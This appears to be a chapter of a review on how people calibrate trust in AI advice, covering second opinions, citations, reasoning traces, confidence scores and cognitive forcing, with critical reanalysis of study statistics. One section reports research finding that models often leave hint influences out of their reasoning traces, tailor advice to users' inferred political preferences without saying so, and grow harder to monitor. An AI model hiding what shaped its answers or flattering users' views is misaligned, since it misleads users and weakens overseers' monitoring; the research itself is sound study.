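People often consult just one adviser besides the AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments in which online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI judged 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw the answer of another worker who had judged the same review alone.

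Lu and colleagues picked these other workers by how often they agreed with the AI, which was about 77%, 50% or 30% of the time. They also report how often each group agreed when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Readers can use these figures to calculate how accurate the second opinions were and how likely the AI was to be wrong when one disagreed with it.

| Second opinions that agreed with the AI | Right on their own | AI right when they agreed | AI right when they disagreed |
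|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| Half the time | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Seldom | 42% | 78% | 74% |

Only the workers who often agreed with the AI gave informative second opinions, and even when they disagreed with it, the AI was more likely to be right. The workers who seldom agreed with the AI did worse than chance, so participants should have given their objections almost no weight.

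Lu and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that, without a second opinion, a typical person followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When a second opinion disagreed with the AI, these rates fell to between 67% and 73% for right advice and between 49% and 59% for wrong advice. Reliance fell by similar amounts whether the disagreement came from a good judge or a poor one. A second opinion that agreed with the AI did not raise reliance, and it slightly lowered reliance on wrong advice.

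When second opinions came from workers who often agreed with the AI, participants still followed wrong advice 12 points less often and right advice 6 points less often, so discrimination rose by about 6 points. One reason is that these workers disagreed with 40% of the AI's wrong answers and only 18% of its right ones. Participants could therefore react to every disagreement in the same way and still reject a larger share of the wrong advice than of the right advice. Accuracy did not improve, because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. At these rates, a second opinion would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time.

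In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI with a different algorithm. The opinions were the same as before, and their stated source made no significant difference. Second opinions again lowered reliance on both right and wrong advice, and significantly lowered accuracy in two of the four groups that saw them.

In the third experiment, 336 people saw a second opinion only if they asked for one. About a third of those who had the option used it. Among 31 people who had asked for opinions from workers who often agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% in a matched group without the option, and underreliance did not rise significantly. The result is promising, but the group was very small and its members chose to ask. Matching on age, education and similar traits can't rule out that they were more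 careful to begin with.

### Why conflict matters in some experiments and not others

The film and car experiments seem to contradict each other. In the film experiment, disagreement lowered reliance on the reviews, but agreement did not raise it. In the car experiment, agreement raised reliance, but conflict did not lower it.

Part of the difference may come from how much people already relied on the AI. Those judging film reviews followed it on most of them, which left little room for agreement to raise reliance and plenty for disagreement to lower it. Those judging cars followed only about 70% of correct advice and 58% of wrong advice without the separate assessments.

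The conflicts also differed in strength. When a second adviser disagreed about a film, the split was one against one. When the two assessments of a car conflicted, one of them still agreed with the overall verdict, so people saw two verdicts against one. They could also assume that the AI had already weighed the photographs against the specifications, since the overall verdict used both. The results from panels of three are consistent with this explanation, because a two-to-one split lowered switching only slightly compared with a single adviser, while unanimity raised it a great deal.

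Finally, the effect of conflict depends on what it is compared with. Mishra and colleagues compared visible conflict with hidden conflict and found no difference. Tsuchiya and Baba mostly compared divided panels with unanimous ones. Conflict also had an effect in the car study when compared with agreement. People who saw the assessments followed 53% of wrong advice when the assessments conflicted and 75% when they agreed. These explanations are conjectures, because no experiment has varied the starting level of reliance and the balance of votes separately.

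### Agreement with what the user expected

A user's own judgment is another adviser, and how much its disagreement with the AI should matter depends on how good that judgment is. Suppose she is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. On a yes/no question, the AI is right in 82% of the cases where they agree and in 67% of those where they disagree. An answer that surprises her is therefore worth checking, but if she can't check it, she should still follow it. If her expectations are usually wrong, as on the surprising factual questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment, surprise can be a reason to trust the AI more.

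Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, studied such surprises with 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience in selecting staff. Participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an AI's score for each from 0 to 100, and gave their own rating. Three of the AI's scores were accurate when judged against the ratings of six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low.

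People's ratings were on average 14.7 points away from the accurate scores and 26.9 points away from the inaccurate ones. They also found the inaccurate scores less expected and trusted the AI less after seeing them (2.53 out of 5, compared with 2.97).

Hunsicker and colleagues then estimated how much of each effect was explained by violated expectations. Accuracy raised trust by 0.44 points, and expectations accounted for all of it. Accuracy also brought people's ratings 12.3 points closer to the AI's scores, and expectations accounted for 5.3 of these points. People may therefore change how far they follow an AI for reasons other than surprise. One possibility is anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have seen, even if they doubt it.

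The experiment randomly varied accuracy, but not expectations. People reported whether the AI's score was what they expected after giving their own rating, in the same set of questions that measured trust. Someone who had just given a very different rating would naturally call the AI's score unexpected. The researchers had planned to test perceived competence as the link between accuracy and trust, and later switched to expectations. The results are consistent with the idea that surprise lowers trust but don't establish it.

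Half the participants also saw a chart of how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, raised or lowered the score. The charts for inaccurate scores were wrong in ways people could check. In one chart, English skills and the final grade lowered the score of an applicant whose CV showed fluent English and an above-average grade. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such mismatches to make the errors more surprising.

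People with charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people without charts, but the charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. An explanation should do the opposite, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis of one kind of chart. People who saw the charts felt they understood the AI better (3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58), but they found the wrong scores no more surprising, even though the evidence against those scores was in the CV on the same page.

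## Sources and visible reasoning

The hiring experiment did not point people to the line in the CV that contradicted a wrong score. Chatbots often provide this kind of pointer by linking to sources and displaying the model's reasoning. Users can usually check only the sources, though both seem to show where an answer came from.

### Two kinds of traceability

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take two medicines together, and mentions that a friend thinks it is fine. The chatbot answers that the combination is safe. It links to a patient leaflet and displays reasoning that compares the medicines' ingredients.

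The link lets him trace a claim to outside evidence. He can open the leaflet and see whether it supports the answer. As with the route through the maze, it doesn't matter whether the system used the leaflet to produce the answer or found it afterwards. He still has to spend time checking, and to judge whether the leaflet is reliable.

The displayed reasoning appears to show him how the model reached its answer, but he can't tell from the text whether the model relied on the ingredients or repeated the friend's opinion.

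He can still check the claims about the medicines. If the reasoning lists an ingredient that isn't on the packet, he has found a mistake but hasn't learned how the system reached its answer.

### Citations and trust

Citations might raise trust even if nobody follows them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were shown with zero, one or five citations. The researchers found the citations by searching Google for each finished answer, so even the relevant ones were not the answer's sources. Some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions.

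Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second was not. After adjustment for age, education and similar traits, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. The abstract states that random citations also raised trust significantly, but the published figures don't establish this.

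Even the main result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people, which exaggerates the significance of chance differences between the groups. The effect of random citations is also puzzling. Participants saw only bracketed numbers unless they hovered over them to reveal the web address, so most could not have known that the citations were random.

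Ding and colleagues counted this mouse movement as checking. People did it for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). They had to do it before opening a link, so they read a source for at most a tenth of the answers. People were more likely to check at least once if they saw five citations (59 of 101) than if they saw one (24 of 96).

People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them, as when a car owner leaves a mechanic to work alone. On this account, people checked because they were already suspicious. But they may also have lost trust because of what they found. Checking a random citation did not noticeably lower people's trust in later answers.

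The researchers did not record whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether citations improved calibration. It does suggest that people treat a citation as a sign of quality, much as they treat a fluent explanation.

### Evidence in the same window

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source either, although sources made people follow fewer wrong answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents for each claim one click away in the same window. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, a language model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage.

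Half of the model's verdicts were wrong, and participants could either use the verdict or do more research. One group saw the verdict and certainty restated without an explanation. Another read why the model had reached its verdict, and a third read why it was more or less certain. Both explanations quoted the evidence.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
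| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, but people who got them read less. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. Those groups did about as well as the group without them, perhaps because the explanations pointed to the relevant passages. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where people with explanations had no article to check them against, explanations made judgment much worse.

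Across all three groups, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues suggest that embedding the evidence made checking easier, though people may also have taken fact-checking more seriously than trivia questions. The task design may have mattered too. In early trials, participants read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers asked whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true, and added a five-minute time limit.

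A discrimination of nearly 40 points is higher than in most of the experiments so far, but we can't tell whether the evidence caused it, because everyone had the evidence and there was no comparison group. Another possible explanation is that participants could choose to do more research without penalty, while people in most other experiments could reject the AI's answer only by committing to another one.

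People with lower trust in the AI reported using the evidence more often (correlation −0.29), while those with higher trust reported using the explanations more often (0.26). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This fits the earlier calculation, in which trust makes checking less worthwhile. However, both correlations are weak, and participants rated their trust only at the end, when contradictory evidence might already have lowered it.

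Across all participants, people with more trust used the verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.43), but the paper reports negative correlations within each of the three groups. The groups differed so little in trust and in use of the verdicts that these figures can hardly all be right.

Evidence can also persuade people by how it looks. The researchers had removed the source names, so participants looked for other signs of reliability, and some trusted documents more if they contained statistics.

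The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this study as a chapter, so its finding that people valued the underlying evidence most comes from the same 208 participants and is not independent confirmation.

### Telling people which answer has no source

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, studied answers that a language model writes from retrieved documents. Crowd workers saw two answers to the same question and chose which they trusted more. One answer drew on relevant passages. The other came from the model's memory alone or covered only one aspect of the topic. The workers then saw the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation:

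- Source attribution listed the passages that supported the answer.
- Factual grounding linked each statement to its supporting passage.
- Information coverage showed whether the answer left out important aspects of the topic.

Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 comparisons they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Factual grounding accounted for 27 of these switches, source attribution for 23 and information coverage for 19.

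This is a large change, but the explanations made it largely predictable. For an answer written from memory, the explanation stated that the answer had no traceable origin or that readers could not cross-check its claims. As with the chatbot that marked wrong statements in red, the designers already knew which answer was worse. A real system would have to detect the problem itself, which is easy when it has retrieved nothing but hard when it has misread a document.

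The sample was also small. Six of the 21 workers completed every set of questions, supplying 180 of the 300 comparisons. Everyone judged the pairs first without explanations and then with them, and no control group judged them twice without explanations. An answer from memory might also have been correct, so how often workers preferred the sourced answer does not exactly measure how often they preferred the correct one.

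The workers' comments show where sources matter less. Several dismissed citations on questions of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. Others preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

### How faithful reasoning traces are

Researchers can test whether a model's visible reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, which ordinary users seldom can. They add a misleading hint to a question and see whether the model's answer changes to match it. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention it.

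*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Only the reasoning trace mentioned the hint in 55.4% of cases, both the trace and the answer did in 32.4%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. Someone who read the trace would have seen the hint mentioned in about 88% of cases, compared with 33% for someone who read only the answer. But the researchers counted keyword references, and a trace can refer to a hint without stating that it affected the answer.

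The results depend heavily on how researchers score the traces. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one automatic method rated 69.7% of the traces faithful, while another rated 82.6% faithful. Some models acknowledged hints far more often in their traces than in their answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged them in 93% of its traces and none of its answers.

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as whether she was liberal or conservative, then asked for advice on matters like a county vote on resettling refugees. When an answer followed the user's preference, they checked whether the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to her.

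Every model recorded this decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when it read a plain summary. Every model also recorded it less often when the information came through a tool, such as a search of the user's files, than when it was in the user's message, by 8 percentage points for one model and 77 for another. More assistants now read people's files and emails, so users may get tailored advice in the conditions where the trace is least likely to show the tailoring.

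A reasoning trace can affect a model's answer even when it leaves out other things that influenced that answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three models and measured how often the answers still contained an element that was normally present more than 99% of the time. The rate fell to about 26% or 44% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the hint, and below 15% for the two Qwen models.

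The evidence on the newest commercial models comes mainly from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026. Monitorability is how well someone who reads a trace can detect what a model is doing. OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks without a trace. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, although its traces remained legible.

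Davies and Bearman recommend five measures, including a set of faithfulness tests, but none of the three companies published all five. The companies' disclosures also rely mostly on private tests that outsiders can't easily repeat.

### What users see and can follow

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of these traces, while DeepSeek R1 makes the full trace available. Davies and Bearman mention two reasons for companies to withhold traces: competitors could train their own models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information.

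A summary of the reasoning trace may misrepresent the trace as well as the computation. It also has to omit parts of the trace, and readers in Park and colleagues' experiment noticed missing steps less than any other kind of error.

Even a complete trace is hard to read as a record of the process. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems, removed one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

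Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each time choosing which of four sentences had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on a choice, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

In one question, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was the sentence that influenced the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." Without it, the model moved on to working out something else. A reader might instead expect the later sentence to depend on the one stating that James runs 60 metres in each sprint.

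This example also shows that a reader could understand the solution perfectly and still fail the test, because the test is about what made the model write a particular sentence next, not which facts its final answer depended on. The result supports the claim that people can't reconstruct the model's process from a trace, but not the claim that they can't judge the argument in it.

### Finding a mistake in the reasoning

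In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how well people could judge an AI's argument. They had GPT-5 present its reasoning in six formats and inserted a single mistake into some versions. Fifty people looked for mistakes in all six formats and later chose their favorite. The table gives the results for three of the formats.

| | Wrongly reported a mistake | Found the inserted mistake | Chose it as their favourite |
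|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| A plan, then the steps | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |

People found far more mistakes in plain steps than in reasoning that began with a plan, although slightly more of them preferred the plan. The differences in false alarms are less convincing because the percentages correspond to only about 2 false alarms in 26 judgments for plain steps and 5 in 26 for the plan.

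The researchers also tested the formats in slightly different ways. For factual questions, they inserted mistakes into only two of the six formats, including the series of smaller problems. The final answers were correct even when the reasoning contained a mistake, so the experiment measured how well people find errors, not whether they reject wrong advice.

### Reasoning that readers can't check

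Palod and colleagues tested reactions to wrong answers on problems that few participants could solve. The problems were maths, physics and chemistry questions from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew the basic ideas. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

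The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a justification arguing that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model wrote the justifications and the two-sided arguments afterwards, so they did not describe how DeepSeek R1 had reached its answer.

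Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged right}}{\text{all answers judged right}}.$$

They also report precision, *P*, which is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accept. Recall is therefore the rate *H* from the earlier sections. Since half the answers were wrong, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers is

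$$F = H\,\frac{1-P}{P}.$$

When people saw no explanation, precision was 53.3% and recall was 60.9%, so they accepted about 53% of the wrong answers (0.609 × 0.467 / 0.533).

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points | 43.6% |
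| Justification | 75% | 58% | 17 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points | 40.9% |

(The paper also gives acceptance rates directly, and they differ from these by less than two points.)

Palod and colleagues' figures show that the reasoning trace improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones as much as arguments for and against did. The signal detection measure of this ability, *d′*, was 0.19 with no explanation, 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with the two-sided arguments. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments genuinely improved it.

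The trace made people more willing to accept answers overall, moving *c* from −0.18 to −0.42. With two-sided arguments, *c* stayed almost the same, at −0.19. Only the two-sided arguments clearly moved both rates in the right direction, which is an advantage if accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either the trace or two-sided arguments, but the two displays tied only because half the answers were wrong. If the same acceptance rates held for a system that was right 90% of the time, people would judge 73% of its answers correctly with the trace and 66% with two-sided arguments. For a system that was right 25% of the time, the figures would be 53% and 57%.

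These differences are all uncertain because each group made only about 200 judgments. Even if the judgments were all independent, the margin of error for a difference in discrimination between two groups would be about 19 points, which is more than any gain in the table. The experiment therefore can't show that either display improved discrimination. It also can't show that traces make people accept more wrong answers, since that rate rose by only two points.

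The false-trust measure causes a further problem. Palod and colleagues write that traces and justifications increased false trust, but the rate was highest when people saw no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge. Arithmetic also plays a part, because the measure falls when people accept more right answers, even if they accept more wrong ones too. For a system that is right in a share *q* of cases, it equals

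$$\frac{(1-q)F}{qH+(1-q)F}.$$

It is useful for estimating how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong, but it can improve while people get worse at rejecting mistakes.

### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation gives reasons for and against an answer, including objections people might not think of themselves. Palod and colleagues compare it to peer review, in which an editor weighs a paper's strengths and weaknesses. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which reasons against an AI's prediction reduced overreliance more than supporting reasons did. It proposes showing these opposing reasons only when a user's trust is high, so that they don't also discourage people who trust the system too little.

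The arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the case against the wrong ones is stronger. In one of the exam problems, DeepSeek R1 solved an integral correctly. The case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting to halve a quantity, but didn't show that the model had made any of them. An attentive reader might notice this and keep the answer. A reader who couldn't follow the mathematics would see only that every answer came with objections, and might become more cautious about all the answers.

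### Familiarity with the problem

Before seeing each of the AI's answers, participants in Palod and colleagues' study said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows how often they judged the answer correctly, with false trust in brackets.

| | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
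| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Justification | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation or only a summary. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, and a long trace or a list of objections may only have distracted them. However, the sample sizes in this column are tiny. Figures such as 61.5% and 63.6% would fit groups of 13 and 11 judgments.

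Two-sided arguments worked best for people who might have solved the problem with more time. This fits the idea that explanations help most when people could recognise a good argument but not easily produce it. Among people who could not solve the problem at all, the full trace did slightly better than two-sided arguments on both measures. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments for this group too, but their figures offer little support for that recommendation.

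### Which explanations seemed to reveal the process

After each answer, participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said yes most often for the justifications (83%), even though another model had written these without access to the process. The figures were 72% for the two-sided arguments, 64% for the summaries and 57% for the traces.

People's reactions to the traces may explain part of the trace's apparent benefit. The published percentages imply the following counts:

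| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace seemed helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace seemed unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

People accepted nearly every answer when the trace made sense to them, and were much more selective when it didn't. Answers were also somewhat more likely to be wrong when people found the trace unhelpful (56%, compared with 45%), so a confusing trace may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. But participants rated each trace after judging the answer, and some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

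## Confidence scores, stated limits and designs that make people think first

A confusing reasoning trace is at best a weak sign that an answer is wrong. Designers can give users a more direct sign by displaying the system's estimate of how likely it is to be right. They can also tell users where the system tends to fail, or make them think before they see its advice. All of these measures have drawbacks, usually that they require extra effort or lead people to reject correct advice.

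### What a calibrated score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the answers with a score of 80%, about 80% should be right, and the same should hold for every other score:

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{score}=p)=p.$$

A calibrated score, like calibrated trust in a system as a whole, can be useless for judging a particular answer. For example, a system that is right in 75% of cases could display 75% every time. Suppose another system is also right in 75% of cases, but displays 95% in half of all cases and 55% in the other half, and both scores are calibrated. Someone who followed its advice only when it displayed 95% would follow 63% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice, a discrimination of 53 points.

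On a yes/no task, however, this person would be right only 70% of the time, compared with 75% if she always followed the system. Advice with a score of 55% is still right more often than wrong, so rejecting all of it lowers her accuracy. The scores help her only if her own judgment is right more than 55% of the time on those cases.

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 online workers judged from census details whether people earned more than $50,000. The workers were right 65% of the time alone, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Workers who saw the AI's confidence score switched to its answer more often when the score was above 80%, while those who saw no score switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores closely matched the AI's accuracy, so workers who saw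 them relied on the AI more when it was more likely to be right.

Even so, seeing the scores did not make the workers' final answers more accurate. The workers were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so their own judgment was not a better option even when its score was low. Zhang and colleagues also tested feature attributions in place of scores and found no effect on when people switched, but only nine people took part.

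### Scores that mislead

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match whether it is correct. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of the puzzles. Each piece of advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence.

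The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was the other way round. People's accuracy rose 20 points on puzzles with calibrated labels and 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated ones.

This definition is unusual because a "calibrated" label revealed whether the advice was right, whereas a system with calibrated scores is still right fairly often when its confidence is low. Each participant also saw both kinds of label, one on eight puzzles and the other on seven, so the experiment compared puzzles rather than systems.

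The odds Fregosi and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how often people changed a right or wrong first answer when the advice conflicted with it.

| Label | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | about 63% | about 32% |
| Medium confidence | about 42% | about 7% |
| Low confidence | about 16% | about 13% |

If right advice always had a high label and wrong advice a low one, these rates would give a discrimination of about 50 points. With the labels reversed, people would follow wrong advice more often than right advice, by about 16 points. Labels evidently have a large effect on whether people follow advice, so it is important that confidence scores are accurate.

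The exact effect sizes are less certain, because each label appeared with different puzzles in a fixed order and no group worked without labels. People told correct recommendations from incorrect ones fairly well even with medium labels, perhaps because they could check some of the puzzles themselves.

Users seldom notice when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

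| Average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI recognised that its scores were too low, and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence scores were too high or too low, and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI then recognised the problem. But they also trusted its answers less, which were 70% accurate in every group, and those with the overconfident AI rejected more correct advice. Their final results did not improve.

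A designer might even exaggerate an AI's confidence on purpose. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people sometimes made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have. Exaggeration may help people who trust a good system too little, but, like a persuasive explanation, it would make a poor system equally convincing.

### What people are told and what they experience

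Designers can also tell people in advance how well a system performs. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected trust more than its confidence scores did.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried to separate what people are told from what they experience. They randomly assigned 418 people in the United Kingdom to one of five introductions to an AI system that looks for melanoma in images of skin:

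- The first had no example predictions.
- Another had two examples in which the system was confident.
- Another had two examples in which it was not confident.
- Another had one example of each kind.
- The last had one of each kind and also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

Participants then judged 15 cases from one of five sets, which differed in how well the system performed. For each case they saw a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The average ratings were between 70 and 72. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between people's ratings and the system's measured performance, such as the share of its predictions that were right.

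The introductions made little difference, and confident and unconfident examples had much the same effect. The clearest difference was between people who learned about the system's limits and people who saw no examples. Their calibration differed significantly in three of six analyses of trust and four of six analyses of estimated accuracy. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning about the limits, because the people who did so had also seen examples.

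The set of cases seemed to matter much more. It explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, and the introductions added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that participants noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. But the measure could produce this result even if nobody noticed a difference. If everyone always rated their trust at 70, people whose set had 70% correct predictions would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose set had 50% would be 20 points off. The unadjusted trust ratings don't have this problem. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in those ratings, and the introductions added about 5%.

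Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they saw scores and pictures but never learned which predictions were right. Patients using such an app at home often wouldn't find out either. The analysis compared average trust with average performance, so it doesn't show whether people trusted right predictions more than wrong ones.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

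If people judge explanations by superficial features, a designer could try to make them think harder. Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgment at the moment of decision. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. An AI system can require people to decide before they see its advice, make them wait for the advice, or show it only when they ask.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared these three designs with displays that showed advice and an explanation immediately. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. In the rest, it failed to detect that ingredient in the picture.

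The table gives the results for picking the ingredient. The rates for right advice are calculated from the reported averages.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation at once | 72% | 64% | 8 points | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 48% | 19 points | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than doubled discrimination but barely changed accuracy. People rejected more of the wrong advice, but also somewhat more of the right advice, which was three times as common. Much of the harm from wrong advice also remained. When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people without any AI.

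People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, versus 2.64). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though those differences could be due to chance. Forcing helped people who enjoy mental effort somewhat more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing made both groups better at finding the ingredient to replace, but only those who enjoy effort became significantly better at also choosing the best replacement.

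Later experiments have not clearly confirmed the benefit. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people to answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. They answered each question alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of six kinds of support. These included text or visual explanations, the AI's confidence, and questions from the AI that prompted people to reflect.

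The AI's suggestion alone did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People corrected 42% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and abandoned 46% of their right first answers when the AI was wrong.

The evidence on the six kinds of support is weak because only 18 people used each one. The paper also contradicts itself about which kinds improved accuracy. Its abstract lists text explanations, confidence levels and a chart of past performance, while its results section reports significant gains for visual explanations and confidence levels. Only confidence levels appear in both. The reflective questions did not significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because they took too much effort.

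Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested more directly the effect of having people decide before they see an AI's advice. Their 298 participants predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the other half had to make their own prediction first. Within each half, some participants also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, and participants who decided first were right 67% of the time before they saw its advice.

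Deciding first *increased* overreliance. The effect was 0.46 on the scale of the statistical model, enough to raise a rate of 50% to about 61%. Agreement with the AI across all cases rose much less (0.18, not quite significant), so deciding first probably made discrimination worse. It also lengthened the whole study from an average of 13.8 minutes to 16.4. The explanations had no significant effect on overreliance.

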